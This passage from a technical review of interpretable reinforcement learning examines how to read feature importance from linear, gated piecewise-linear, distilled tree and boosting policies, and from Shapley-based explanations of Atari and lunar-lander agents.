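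These tasks are easier than they look, because the robots always start in nearly the same position. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push made their walking robot fall, and it could not get up. When they trained from more varied starting positions, a linear policy learned to get up, but it walked less efficiently than a neural network policy.

### Units

As in the Mountain Car formula, a coefficient's size is a poor guide to importance by itself, because it depends on the input's unit. The cart-pole program that Hu and colleagues found has a coefficient of 0.31 for the cart's position and 6.6 for the pole's angle in radians. If the angle were in degrees, its coefficient would be 6.6 · π/180 ≈ 0.12. It would change from the largest coefficient to the smallest, yet the policy would push the cart in the same direction in every state.

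The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by its input's standard deviation. In a wage model from *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a page in the manual of the machine learning library scikit-learn, this changes the coefficient for not belonging to a union from −0.117 to about −0.05, and the coefficient for age from −0.031 to about −0.36.

The remedy is less reliable for policies, because a policy affects how much its own inputs vary. Suppose the cart-pole program keeps the pole so steady that its angle has a standard deviation of 0.01, while the cart's position has a standard deviation of 0.5. The rescaled coefficients are 0.07 for the angle and 0.16 for the position. The angle looks less important because the policy controls it so well. Mania and colleagues rescale the inputs during training, using every state seen since training began. This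 puts the coefficients in common units, but those units partly reflect how the robot moved before it learned to walk.

### Correlated inputs

When two inputs move together, several sets of coefficients can produce the same behavior. Suppose a linear policy for Pong has to choose a target height for its paddle, and the opponent is always level with the ball. These three formulas then always agree:

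- target = ball
- target = opponent
- target = 3 · ball − 2 · opponent

With the ball and the opponent both at 100, each formula gives 100. The three formulas give the opponent's position a coefficient of 0, 1 and −2, and ordinary play would not show which is right. If the opponent stays at 170 while the ball is at 100, the formulas give 100, 170 and −40. In scikit-learn's wage data, age and work experience are correlated in this way. Refitting the model to different parts of the data sometimes gave age a positive coefficient and experience a negative one, and sometimes the reverse.

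An input can also have a large coefficient only because it helps cancel a disturbance in another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the quantity of interest and d is a disturbance. Suppose s is a robot's tilt and d is the drift of its sensor. If the tilt is 3 and the drift is 5, the inputs are 8 and 5, and x₁ − x₂ recovers the tilt. The coefficients 1 and −1 are equally large, although x₂ alone contains no information about the tilt.

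Whether this makes the coefficients misleading depends on what importance means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates an input's influence on a model's decision from its statistical relation to what the model is supposed to predict. The drift reading influences the decision but has no statistical relation to that target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) concludes that even a simple model can't be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how its inputs depend on each other. It also shows that the same problem affects popular importance scores for neural networks, including Shapley values.

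If someone only wants to know how a policy reacts, a feature's importance naturally means its influence on the decision. The coefficients of a linear policy measure this influence correctly once the features are in comparable units. Someone who wants to infer what the policy is tracking, as in Pong, needs to distinguish that from influence on the decision.

### Eight formulas and a gate

A network with ReLU units is already piecewise linear. As long as the same units are on, its output before any final squashing is a linear formula of the inputs, and when a unit switches on or off, a different formula applies. But the number of formulas is very large. Wabartha and Pineau counted the formulas used by a network controlling a simulated running cheetah. The network, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control, used about 950 different formulas in 1,000 steps,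 so each explained roughly one step.

Their own design, the HyperCombinator, fixes the number of formulas in advance at, for example, 8 or 64. A neural network called the gate looks at the state s and picks one formula, or sub-policy, k. The action is then

a = tanh(w_k · s + b),

where w_k · s is the weighted sum of the inputs and tanh squashes the result to between −1 and 1. All the sub-policies share the constant b. Only the chosen sub-policy acts. *Regularizing Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, an earlier paper with a similar design, instead blends its sub-policies, so a reader can't attribute an action to just one of them.

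The gate's choice jumps like a tree's, so training it needs a workaround. The HyperCombinator uses a technique called Gumbel-Softmax:

1. The gate gives each sub-policy a score. With three sub-policies, the scores might be 2, 1 and 0.
2. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, here about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. During training updates, the algorithm adds random noise to each score and takes the highest. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each sub-policy wins with exactly its probability. The second and third sub-policies therefore get tried about a third of the time.
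4. To calculate how the gate should change, the algorithm uses a straight-through gradient, as SYMPOL does, based on a smooth version of this choice.

When the agent acts, it leaves out the noise and always uses the sub-policy with the highest score.

The gate can collapse during training and pick the same sub-policy in every state, which turns the agent into an ordinary linear policy. To prevent this, Wabartha and Pineau reward the gate for spreading its choices over the sub-policies. For harder tasks, they also penalize large weights in the gate's last layer and raise the temperature setting, which spreads the smooth version of the choice more evenly over the sub-policies.

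### Six properties

Wabartha and Pineau list six properties that an interpretable piecewise-linear policy should ideally have, and say which ones the HyperCombinator satisfies.

| Property | What it requires | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-policy transparency | A person can follow how the sub-policy computes the action | yes |
| Assignment transparency | A person can follow how the gate picks the sub-policy | no |
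| Separation | Exactly one sub-policy acts at each step | yes |
| Counterfactual reasoning | A person can compare the chosen sub-policy with the others | yes |
| Generalization | Each sub-policy also applies to similar inputs | yes |
| Causality | The policy shows how each input causally affects success | no |

Because eight formulas have to cover the whole task, the agent must reuse them across many states. This makes generalization plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The counterfactual property is also limited, because a person can calculate what the other seven sub-policies would have done but can't tell from the coefficients what change in the state would have made the gate choose one of them.

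The HyperCombinator's lack of assignment transparency is a serious problem because its gate, the part that can't be read, is larger than the network it replaces. In the control experiments, the gate has three layers of 1,024 units, while the SAC baseline's entire policy has two.

Even the readable part can be long. The cheetah has 17 inputs and six joints, so eight sub-policies have 816 coefficients and 64 have 6,528.

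### What the restriction costs

Wabartha and Pineau tested the agents on 23 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots and simpler systems, with ten training runs per task. The scores below are averages over the middle half of all runs, which limits the effect of outliers.

| Agent | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCombinator, 8 sub-policies | 0.81 | 0.78–0.83 |
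| HyperCombinator, 64 sub-policies | 0.85 | 0.83–0.87 |
| SAC with a neural network | 0.87 | 0.86–0.88 |

After a million training steps, the agent was at most 3% worse than SAC on 57% of the tasks with eight sub-policies, and on 78% with 64 sub-policies. Wabartha and Pineau also trained agents for five million steps on the cheetah and three humanoid tasks. In these longer runs, the HyperCombinator often learned faster at first, but SAC eventually matched or overtook it.

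Shrinking the neural network did not work as well. On the cheetah task, the small SAC networks that reached a return of 700 used at least 200 different formulas per run, while the HyperCombinator exceeded that return with eight. The gate thus makes a short list of formulas far more capable, but much of the agent's skill may therefore lie in the choice between them.

### Cycles in the cheetah and modes in the maze

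A person can read the coefficients and also watch which sub-policy the gate picks over time. In the cheetah running task, the agent with eight sub-policies went through them in a repeating cycle, using one for several steps before switching to another. This fits the repeating stride of running. The cheetah also runs in strides under the SAC network, but the sequence of formulas shows no such pattern because the network almost never uses the same formula twice.

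In a maze, a four-legged robot alternated between sub-policies 0 and 1 to walk straight and between 2 and 3 to turn. One run began with sub-policies 2 and 3, and a video showed that the robot had started out facing the wrong way. The sequence therefore matched what the robot was doing, but the labels "straight" and "turning" came from watching the robot rather than from the coefficients. The labels may also be too simple, since Wabartha and Pineau describe sub-policies 2 and 3 as also carrying the robot along the bottom corridor in a run through a U-shaped maze.

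The pattern does not always appear. After half a million training steps, one agent with 64 sub-policies showed a clear structure and needed 410 steps to reach the goal. After two million, it needed only 252, but the structure was hard to see. Another agent, with 16 sub-policies, solved a different maze without ever showing an obvious structure.

In the mazes, all versions of the HyperCombinator also needed more experience than the neural baseline and failed more often. The version with 64 sub-policies did well in all four mazes, while the one with eight was mostly successful only in the U-shaped maze. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that mazes are harder because the gate has to handle navigation as well as movement. They also trained the HyperCombinator with half the baseline's batch size because of limited computing resources, so the comparison may overstate how much the restriction hurts performance.

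The coefficients are easiest to read in a version of cart-pole where the agent first has to swing the pole up. This task has five inputs and one action, so eight sub-policies have only 40 coefficients. The sub-policy that the agent mainly uses to keep the pole up has a negative coefficient for the cart's velocity, so it pushes left when the cart moves right. Two others are nearly identical, so there are fewer than eight distinct behaviors to understand.

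Reading the coefficients this way depends on labelling the inputs correctly. Wabartha and Pineau explain another large coefficient by saying that the cosine of the pole's angle is around zero when the pole is balanced. That is true if the angle is measured from the horizontal, but if it is measured from the vertical, the sine is the input near zero.

### An input with a coefficient of zero

Wabartha and Pineau say that their method does not provide feature importance, because an input can have a coefficient of zero in the chosen sub-policy and still affect which sub-policy the gate chooses.

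A made-up cleaning robot shows how far this can go. Its inputs are x, the position of its charging station relative to the robot, and its battery level. It has two sub-policies:

- return: a = 0.5x + 0 · battery
- explore: a = −0.5x + 0 · battery

The gate selects "return" when the battery is below 20% and "explore" otherwise. Suppose the station is 2 meters to the right. At 21% battery the action is −1 and the robot drives away from the station, while at 19% the action is 1 and it drives toward the station. The battery level determines which way the robot goes, but its coefficient is zero in every sub-policy, so someone who read only the coefficients would conclude that the robot ignores its battery.

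A formula separates the two effects. Suppose one input i changes by Δ, which takes the state from s to s′, and the gate switches from sub-policy k to sub-policy m. Before squashing, the action changes by

w_{k,i} · Δ + (w_m − w_k) · s′.

The first term is the influence of the input within the current sub-policy, which a person can read from the coefficients. The second is the effect of switching sub-policies. For the robot, the first term is 0 and the second is (0.5 + 0.5) · 2 = 2, which is the whole change from −1 to 1. If the gate does not switch, the second term is zero and the coefficients account for the whole change.

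Even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading. For example, a gate might use the sub-policy x + 2y when x is at most 1 and x − 2y when x is larger. The coefficient of x is 1 in both, but if y is 1, raising x from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the result from 2.9 to −0.9.

An input's influence on the action also differs from its importance for the return. To find out how much the cleaning robot needs its battery reading, someone could fix the reading at 50% for both the gate and the formulas, then see whether the robot runs out of power. Gross and Spieker did something similar when they cut an input's connections in a neural network. Such a test doesn't use the coefficients, so it works equally well on a policy that nobody can read.

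Once the HyperCombinator's gate has selected a sub-policy, a person can see exactly how much each input pushed the action in either direction. This could help an engineer work out why a joint moved too far at one moment. Citing the paper for feature importance is accurate only in this local sense, and Wabartha and Pineau report no measurements of how the gate responds to each input.

### What a readable gate would add

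If the gate were a small decision tree, both effects would be visible. The cleaning robot's policy would be:

```
if battery < 20%:
    a = 0.5x
else:
    a = -0.5x
```

The battery now appears in the test, along with the level at which it matters. A person could also confirm that an input has no effect on the policy by checking that it appears in no test and has a coefficient of zero in every leaf. The tree that Bastani and colleagues used to prove stability in cart-pole already had this form, with one test and a linear formula in each leaf. More recent examples include tree policies with sparse linear controllers, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, and a piecewise-linear tree in a bachelor's thesis by Hellouin de Menibus (2025).

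It is unclear how much a readable gate would reduce performance. Wabartha and Pineau tried an existing method that learns a tree with linear formulas in its leaves. On the cheetah, its average return was still below 400 after 15 million steps, and it ended up using a single linear formula. The HyperCombinator did far better with a million steps. However, the tree method used an older training algorithm, and an ordinary neural network trained with that algorithm also stayed below 400. When they trained the tree with SAC instead, it came much closer to the HyperCombinator, but this version blended the formulas in all its leaves, so one could no longer tell which formula was responsible for an action.

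Even with a readable gate, correlated inputs would still be a problem. If the cleaning robot's battery always fell to 20% after two hours of work in training, a tree could test the time instead of the battery level and behave identically there. A person reading the tree would see that it tests the time, and could then try the robot with a worn battery that runs down in one hour.

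## Walking robots and scheduling: importance read from simpler controllers

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, rank inputs by their importance for a whole controller, whereas the HyperCombinator's coefficients describe only the formula in use at one moment. They distill neural networks that control a four-legged robot's walking into three simpler kinds of model, then measure how much these models use each input.

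### Three forms of controller

The robot, a simulated Unitree A1, has a hip, a thigh and a calf joint in each leg. The controller sets target angles for all twelve joints fifty times a second.

A gradient boosting machine adds up many small decision trees, each of which predicts the error that the earlier ones left. Suppose the expert sets a hip to 0.50 and the model starts from the average over all recorded states, 0.30. The first tree might estimate the missing part at 0.20. The algorithm adds only a tenth of this, which gives 0.32, and the next tree is fitted to the remaining 0.18. Acero and Li used the default settings of scikit-learn's *GradientBoostingRegressor*, which builds 100 trees of depth 3, so with one model per joint the controller would have 1,200 trees and up to 9,600 leaves.

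To calculate one joint's target by hand, a person would have to follow 100 paths and add up 100 numbers. A computer can still score each input's importance by adding up how much the tests on that input reduced the prediction error. Such a score may show that the model relies heavily on foot height, but not whether raising the foot raises or lowers the target. Acero and Li also used permutation importance, which doesn't require looking inside the model. It shuffles one input's values among the recorded states and measures how much worse the predictions become.

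An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is easier to read because it adds up one curve per input:

target = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

It can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Each curve works as a lookup table that a person can plot (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019, *InterpretML*). For example, if β₀ is 0.10, a foot height of 5 cm adds 0.08, and a previous hip target of 0.3 adds 0.25, then the new target is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.43. The usual importance score for an input is the average size of its contribution, |f(x)|, over the training data.

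Symbolic regression evolves an equation, which Acero and Li allowed to include addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, cubes, sines and tanh. An input's importance could be measured by the partial derivative, the rate at which the target changes with that input, but this rate depends on the state. For a term p³, the derivative is 3p², which is 0.03 at p = 0.1 and 3 at p = 1. Acero and Li skipped this analysis because the equations controlled the robot poorly and could have up to 90 terms each.

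### How well the copies walk

Acero and Li trained a neural expert for each of four gaits, using 205 hours of simulated experience per gait. Distillation took ten minutes of simulated time, or 30 runs of 20 seconds. They used a variant of DAgger in which the expert acts at every step at first but only at every eighth step by the end. Without this gradual handover, the distilled controllers' gaits were unstable.

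The table gives R², the share of the variation in the expert's actions that each copy reproduces on held-out data.

| Gait | Boosted trees | EBM | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.681 |
| Trot | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.733 |
| Pace | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.733 |
| Bound | 0.954 | 0.964 | 0.656 |

An R² of 0.971 means a typical error of about 17% of the actions' standard deviation. For the walking equation, the typical error is about 56%.

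The equations could not keep the robot going for more than a couple of gait cycles, although they did well when the expert took every second action. The boosted trees and EBMs completed full test runs by themselves. In walking, the boosted trees earned over 10% more reward than the expert, and both kinds of model beat the expert by about 3% in trotting, 2% in pacing and almost 7% in bounding, mostly by following the commanded speed and turning rate more closely.

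### Which inputs mattered for which joints

The most important input for the boosted trees was usually a target the controller had set one step earlier. The result varied between legs, so the entries below list alternatives.

| Gait | Hip | Thigh | Calf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | previous hip target | previous thigh target | previous hip or calf target |
| Trot | previous hip target | previous hip or thigh target | previous hip or calf target |
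| Pace | previous hip target, hip velocity, gait counter or foot height | previous hip target, gait counter or foot height | previous hip or thigh target |
| Bound | previous hip target | previous thigh target | previous calf or hip target |

The gait counter is part of a small state machine that tracks the phase of the gait, and the machine's state is also an input. Permutation importance mostly agreed on the top input but differed on the second or third. The commanded forward speed reached the top three only for thigh joints, and did so in all four gaits. This makes sense because these joints swing the legs forward and back.

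The high rank of previous targets is harder to interpret. At 50 steps per second, a joint's target is usually close to the previous one, so the previous target predicts the next one well even if the expert doesn't rely on it. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light. A policy that always repeats its previous action matches the driver at every step except the one where the light turns green, but it never drives off. They cloned experts for six simulated robots, and in all six the clone's next action was easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's was from its own. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action.

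Acero and Li's boosted trees and EBMs walk unaided, so this problem can't be severe in them. DAgger also helps prevent it, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls DAgger the general but resource-intensive remedy. The copies could still rely on previous targets more than the expert does. Wen and colleagues' test could show this, but Acero and Li report no such comparison.

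### Why the models rank inputs differently

Acero and Li found that the EBMs' most important inputs differed from those of the boosted trees, and they attribute the difference to the form of the model. One likely cause is how the algorithms treat inputs that carry the same information. Ordinary boosting picks whichever input best reduces the error at each test, while an EBM visits the inputs in turn (*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, 2021). An EBM therefore divides a shared signal evenly between inputs. Bosschieter, França and colleagues duplicated an input in a dataset of a million samples, and the EBM learned two identical curves, each with half the signal (*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, 2025).

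Dividing importance evenly between related inputs can change the ranking. Suppose two sensors, A and B, report the same joint angle, which contributes 1.0 to the target on average, while the commanded speed contributes 0.6. Boosted trees that always test A rather than B score A at 1.0, speed at 0.6 and B at 0. An EBM scores speed at 0.6 and each sensor at 0.5, so speed moves from second to first even though the two models set the same targets. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest scoring related inputs as a group, by adding up their contributions in each state before averaging the sizes. The two sensors together then score 1.0 in both models.

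Permutation importance has a similar weakness, because a model can partly make up for a shuffled input with a correlated one. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a model classifies tumors with about 97% accuracy, yet no input appears important.

Trees and EBMs also disagree about importance because they score combinations of inputs differently. A tree of depth 3 can combine three inputs, and its importance score divides the credit among them, while an EBM scores each pair term separately. For the front left hip in trotting, one pair term combined the hind right thigh's previous target with its current angle. It raised the hip target when the previous target was positive and the angle negative, lowered it in the opposite case, and otherwise did almost nothing. The front left and hind right legs move together in a trot, so the term may reflect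 real coordination or just the shared rhythm.

The ranking can also depend on which importance score is used, even for a single model. According to InterpretML's *Group Importances*, the software can use the difference between a curve's highest and lowest values instead of its average size. Suppose one input raises the target by 1 in 1% of states and has no effect otherwise, while another always raises or lowers it by 0.1. With curves centered on zero, the average sizes are about 0.02 and 0.1, but the ranges are 1 and 0.2. Someone looking for an input that matters only in emergencies would need the range.

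### Whether the expert uses the same inputs

Acero and Li conclude that the distilled controllers give insights into how reinforcement learning policies behave. But a distilled controller can match every action of its expert and still use different inputs.

Suppose the expert sets a joint to 2A and the copy sets it to 2B, where A and B are the two sensors above. The sensors always agree, so R² is 1 and both controllers earn the same reward. An importance analysis of the copy assigns all the importance to B, which the expert does not use. More rounds of DAgger would not help, because A equals B in every state the robot can reach. The controllers behave differently only when a sensor fails. If B jams at 0 while A reads 0.3, the expert sets the joint to 0.6 and the copy sets it to 0.

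Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found the same ambiguity in trained networks. They cloned 100 networks from one table of optimal actions for a taxi that has to complete five jobs, varying only the random seed. Model checking proved that 82 of them behaved identically and always finished. The paper lists importance rankings for 21 of these 82, and nine different rankings appear among them. Most differences are small, such as whether fuel comes second or third. None of the rankings can describe the expert that the networks were cloned from, because it is a table and has no internal weighting of inputs.

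The hidden differences affected performance when the task changed. With seven jobs, five of the networks had success probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. Gross and colleagues don't show that the importance rankings would have predicted which networks failed.

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that matching an agent's actions can lead an explanation to highlight irrelevant inputs, and proposes matching the agent's reward instead. Matching the reward can filter out inputs that don't affect it, but can't distinguish controller A from controller B, because both earn the same reward.

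A better check is to change the expert's inputs one at a time. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a cloned driver that brakes only when the brake light on the dashboard is on. Switching the light on and off while watching the human driver would show that the light has no effect on the driver's braking. Acero and Li could have run a similar test by applying permutation importance to the expert network, since the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Shuffling creates combinations of inputs that never occur in practice, so the results would need careful interpretation. Without such a check, their rankings describe only the distilled controllers. That is enough for someone who plans to run one of those controllers on the robot, though Acero and Li tested them only in simulation.

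### Scheduling programs with linear conditions

A program trained without an expert avoids this problem. The developers of DiPRL have also built ProRL, a system that learns such programs for scheduling jobs in a factory. As Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, define the task, each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and the goal is to finish all jobs as early as possible. At each step the program picks one of five standard rules, which then chooses the next job. One of their programs is:

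```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
else if -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    fewest operations remaining first
else:
    shortest next operation first
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD measures how uneven the machines' loads are, JD how uneven the jobs' remaining times are, and ST how uneven the lengths of the unscheduled operations are. With LD = 0.6, AM = 0.2, AO = 0.05, JD = 0.2 and ST = 0.99, the two sums are about −0.62 and 0.19, so the program prioritizes jobs with the fewest operations left. The part of the program that chooses between rules is readable, unlike the HyperCombinator's gate.

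ProRL changes the program's structure at random, tunes each candidate's coefficients with Bayesian optimization (a search method that uses earlier trials to choose the next one), and keeps the best program. The table shows how much longer the schedules take than the best known ones.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Neural network choosing rules | ProRL | Solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
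| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

With 100 practice schedules instead of 10,000, ProRL still did better than the network on all three sizes. But Hu and colleagues train a separate program for each scheduling problem and score it on that same problem. The results show that the search finds good schedules for known problems, and an importance ranking from one program may not hold for another.

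Hu and colleagues say that linearity makes feature importance easy to analyze, even without running the program. This is partly true. All five inputs lie between 0 and 1, so different units don't distort the comparison of their coefficients, and the sign of each coefficient shows which way its input pushes a condition. But some inputs may hardly vary. If the longest unscheduled operation takes 99 minutes and the shortest takes 1, ST is 0.99 and stays there until one of those operations is scheduled. Until then, the ST term, with its coefficient of −1.84, acts mostly as a constant.

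The input AO may matter even less. With 20 jobs on 15 machines there are 300 operations, and at most one per job can be available. If AO is the share of all 300, it can't exceed 0.067, so its coefficient of 1.20 adds at most 0.08. While ST is 0.99, the first sum is at most 0.05, and it reaches that only if AM and JD are both zero. The program would almost never choose the job with the most work remaining at this stage. Hu and colleagues asked a language model to explain the program, and its explanation listed AO as a "strong positive" influence and choosing the job with the most work remaining as the program's first priority. The explanation followed the coefficients and the order of the lines, which don't show how often each line applies.

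Larger programs should perform better but are harder to read, so Hu and colleagues limit the depth to 4. They support this trade-off with a theorem that the gap between the best program and the optimal policy shrinks in proportion to c^d, where d is the depth and c is the factor by which each condition shrinks a region of states. The five inputs span a five-dimensional cube, and halving it along four of its sides reduces its diameter only from about 2.24 to 1.41, whereas four levels with c = 1/2 would shrink it 16-fold. The theorem also applies only to the best possible program, which the search may not find.

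Hu and colleagues report no experiment that varies program depth. The printed program has two conditions and 12 coefficients, while a full program of depth 4 would have 15 conditions and 90 coefficients. It is therefore unknown how much longer the schedules would take if every program had to be as short as the printed one.

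## Feature importance when the agent sees pixels

A person can interpret an importance score for a robot's foot height because foot height has a meaning. Agents that play Atari games from the screen usually receive the last four images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. A score for a single pixel is of little use because that pixel may show a ghost at one moment and a wall at the next. Importance maps combine the scores of many pixels into a picture, but in Pong they highlighted the ball and both paddles without showing how the agent used them.

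Researchers have tried to get around this either by compressing the screen into a few numbers and scoring the importance of each, or by building an agent that selects parts of the scene and looking at what it selects.

### The Shapley value

The first approach uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of dividing what a team earns among its members. Here the team members are the inputs, or features, and the earnings are the policy's output. Let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. With n features, the share of feature i is

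φ_i = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where the sum covers every set C that does not contain i. The last bracket is what feature i adds to that set. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before i.

Suppose a policy has two features and outputs 0 with neither, 4 with only the first, 2 with only the second, and 10 with both.

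| Order in which the features become known | Added by the first | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 4 − 0 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Second, then first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The shares always add up to the total change in output, here 10. The first feature produces 4 alone and the second produces 2. The remaining 4 appears only when both are known, so it is split equally, giving shares of 6 and 4. Removing the first feature from the pair lowers the output by 8, even though its share is 6.

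The number of sets doubles with each added feature. Sixteen features form 65,536 sets, and for 28,224 pixels the number has about 8,500 digits. Programs therefore often estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets. The best-known family of such methods is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations).

### Removing an input from a policy

A trained policy needs all its inputs, so v(C) requires some rule for what to do about the unknown ones. Setting them to zero can create a state that never occurs, where a network's output may be meaningless. The usual alternative averages the policy's output over the states that share the known features, giving more weight to the states the policy visits more often:

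v(C) = Σ Pr(s′ | known features) · π(s′).

This avoids impossible states, but it can give credit to an input that the policy ignores. Suppose a Pong policy sets its paddle's target height to the ball's height, and the opponent is level with the ball in every recorded state. The average target is 60, and the ball is now at 100. Knowing either the ball's height or the opponent's is enough to predict an output of 100, so the two features split the difference of 40 and get 20 each. If the program instead filled in the missing height at random, the ball would get 40 and the opponent 0, which is correct for this policy. But the program would then have to run the policy on states in which the ball and the opponent are far apart, and a network that never saw such states may produce erratic outputs.

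Averaging also causes trouble when the output is an action number. On the lunar lander, 0 means do nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the unknown features make the left and right engines equally likely, the average is 2, which is the main engine. The program can avoid this by working with the probability of each action separately.

### Importance for the action and for the return

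An input can determine an agent's action without much affecting its return. A feature that decides between two actions is equally important to the action in a harmless state and in a critical one, but it has a large effect on the return only in the critical state. VIPER's weights reflect this difference, while a Shapley analysis of the action does not.

An input can also matter to the value estimate but not to the action. In cart-pole, the number of steps left in the game predicts the remaining return well, since each step earns a point, but the agent doesn't need it to decide which way to push. A Shapley analysis of the value estimate would rank it highly, while an analysis of the action might give it zero. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek have applied Shapley values to value estimates, and the two methods described next apply them to the action. Neither analysis measures what happens if the agent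 plays a whole game without the input, because changing one action also changes all the states that follow.

### From Shapley values to a readable policy

Li, Siddique and Cao developed SILVER (Shapley value-based Interpretable Policy Via Explanation Regression) in 2025 for simple tasks with two actions. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, with nine actions, and Road Runner, with 18. Their method works as follows:

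1. Train an agent whose network first compresses the four screen images into 16 numbers.
2. Record 1,000 games and calculate the Shapley value of each of the 16 features in the sampled states. This gives a list of 16 shares per state, called a Shapley vector.
3. Sort the Shapley vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, putting similar vectors together.
4. For each pair of clusters, find the recorded vector that is most nearly the same distance from both centers. This is called a boundary point.
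5. Go back to the state that produced this vector and ask the original policy for its action there. This is the "RL-guided labeling".
6. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to these labeled states.

Nine clusters form 36 pairs, so the readable policy for Ms. Pac-Man learns from 36 states taken from 1,000 games. The Road Runner policy learns from 153 states.

The labels are correct because they come from the policy, but the choice of states is questionable. The clustering doesn't use the actions, so a cluster need not correspond to one. A boundary point may also be far from both clusters. If the centers are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the method ranks (5, 100) above (5.1, 0) because it is equidistant from the centers, even though (5.1, 0) lies between them. A tree fitted to 36 states also can't output an action that is missing from their labels.

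Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, drop the clusters and boundary points. They record every state and the policy's action in it across 1,000 games, calculate the Shapley vectors, and fit the readable policy to all the recorded states. One of their datasets has 173,506 states, where the earlier method would have used 36.

ReShap also drops the connection between the Shapley values and the readable policy. The values only explain which features matter, and the tree would be the same without them. ReShap fits the tree by behavior cloning, without DAgger's rounds of correction.

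### How well the copies play

ReShap's results cover policies trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, which, like PPO, adjusts action probabilities directly. Each result is the copy's return as a percentage of the original policy's.

| Task and original policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
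| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because those policies took the same action in every recorded state, action 8 in Ms. Pac-Man and action 4 in Road Runner. Each distilled tree has a single leaf and matches its policy perfectly. The trees reveal that the policies are useless, but counting the actions would have revealed this just as well.

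The PPO agent for Ms. Pac-Man isn't much more varied. The leaf counts printed for its tree list only four of the nine actions, which makes the agent easier to copy. Atari games also have little randomness of their own, so a policy that always takes its preferred action may play many nearly identical games, which a large tree could memorize. In the lander task, where each flight starts differently, the trees lost between 18% and 54% of the return.

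The percentages also don't show how good the original was. If the DQN lander averaged 20 points, 198.4% would be about 40 points, far below the 200 that count as landing well. Qian and colleagues describe the A2C and DQN landers as weaker agents.

Fidelity predicts these returns poorly. For the DQN lander, the tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the logistic regression earned over four times as much. The contrast is more extreme in the 2025 paper by Qian and colleagues, where a logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9% and played badly, while a tree for Road Runner had a fidelity of 54.7% and slightly outscored the DQN policy it came from.

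The paper concludes that return should be the main measure. That is reasonable for someone who wants to use the copy, but return doesn't show what drives the original. When a tree chooses a different action from its policy in 45% of states, its high return is no reason to believe that it uses the same inputs.

### The lander: inputs with names

The lander's state consists of eight quantities: horizontal and vertical position (x and y), the two velocities (v_x and v_y), the angle θ, the angular velocity ω, and whether the left and right legs touch the ground (c_L and c_R). The linear regression fitted to the PPO policy is

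f = 1.81 − 0.03x − 0.58y − 0.68v_x − 2.69v_y + 1.12θ + 4.57ω − 0.54c_L − 1.12c_R,

and the lander takes the action whose number is closest to f. A reader can check this against what a lander should do. With both legs on the ground and everything else at zero, f is about 0.15, so the engines stay off. In one of the paper's examples, the lander is falling at 0.17 and f comes to 2.02, so it fires the main engine.

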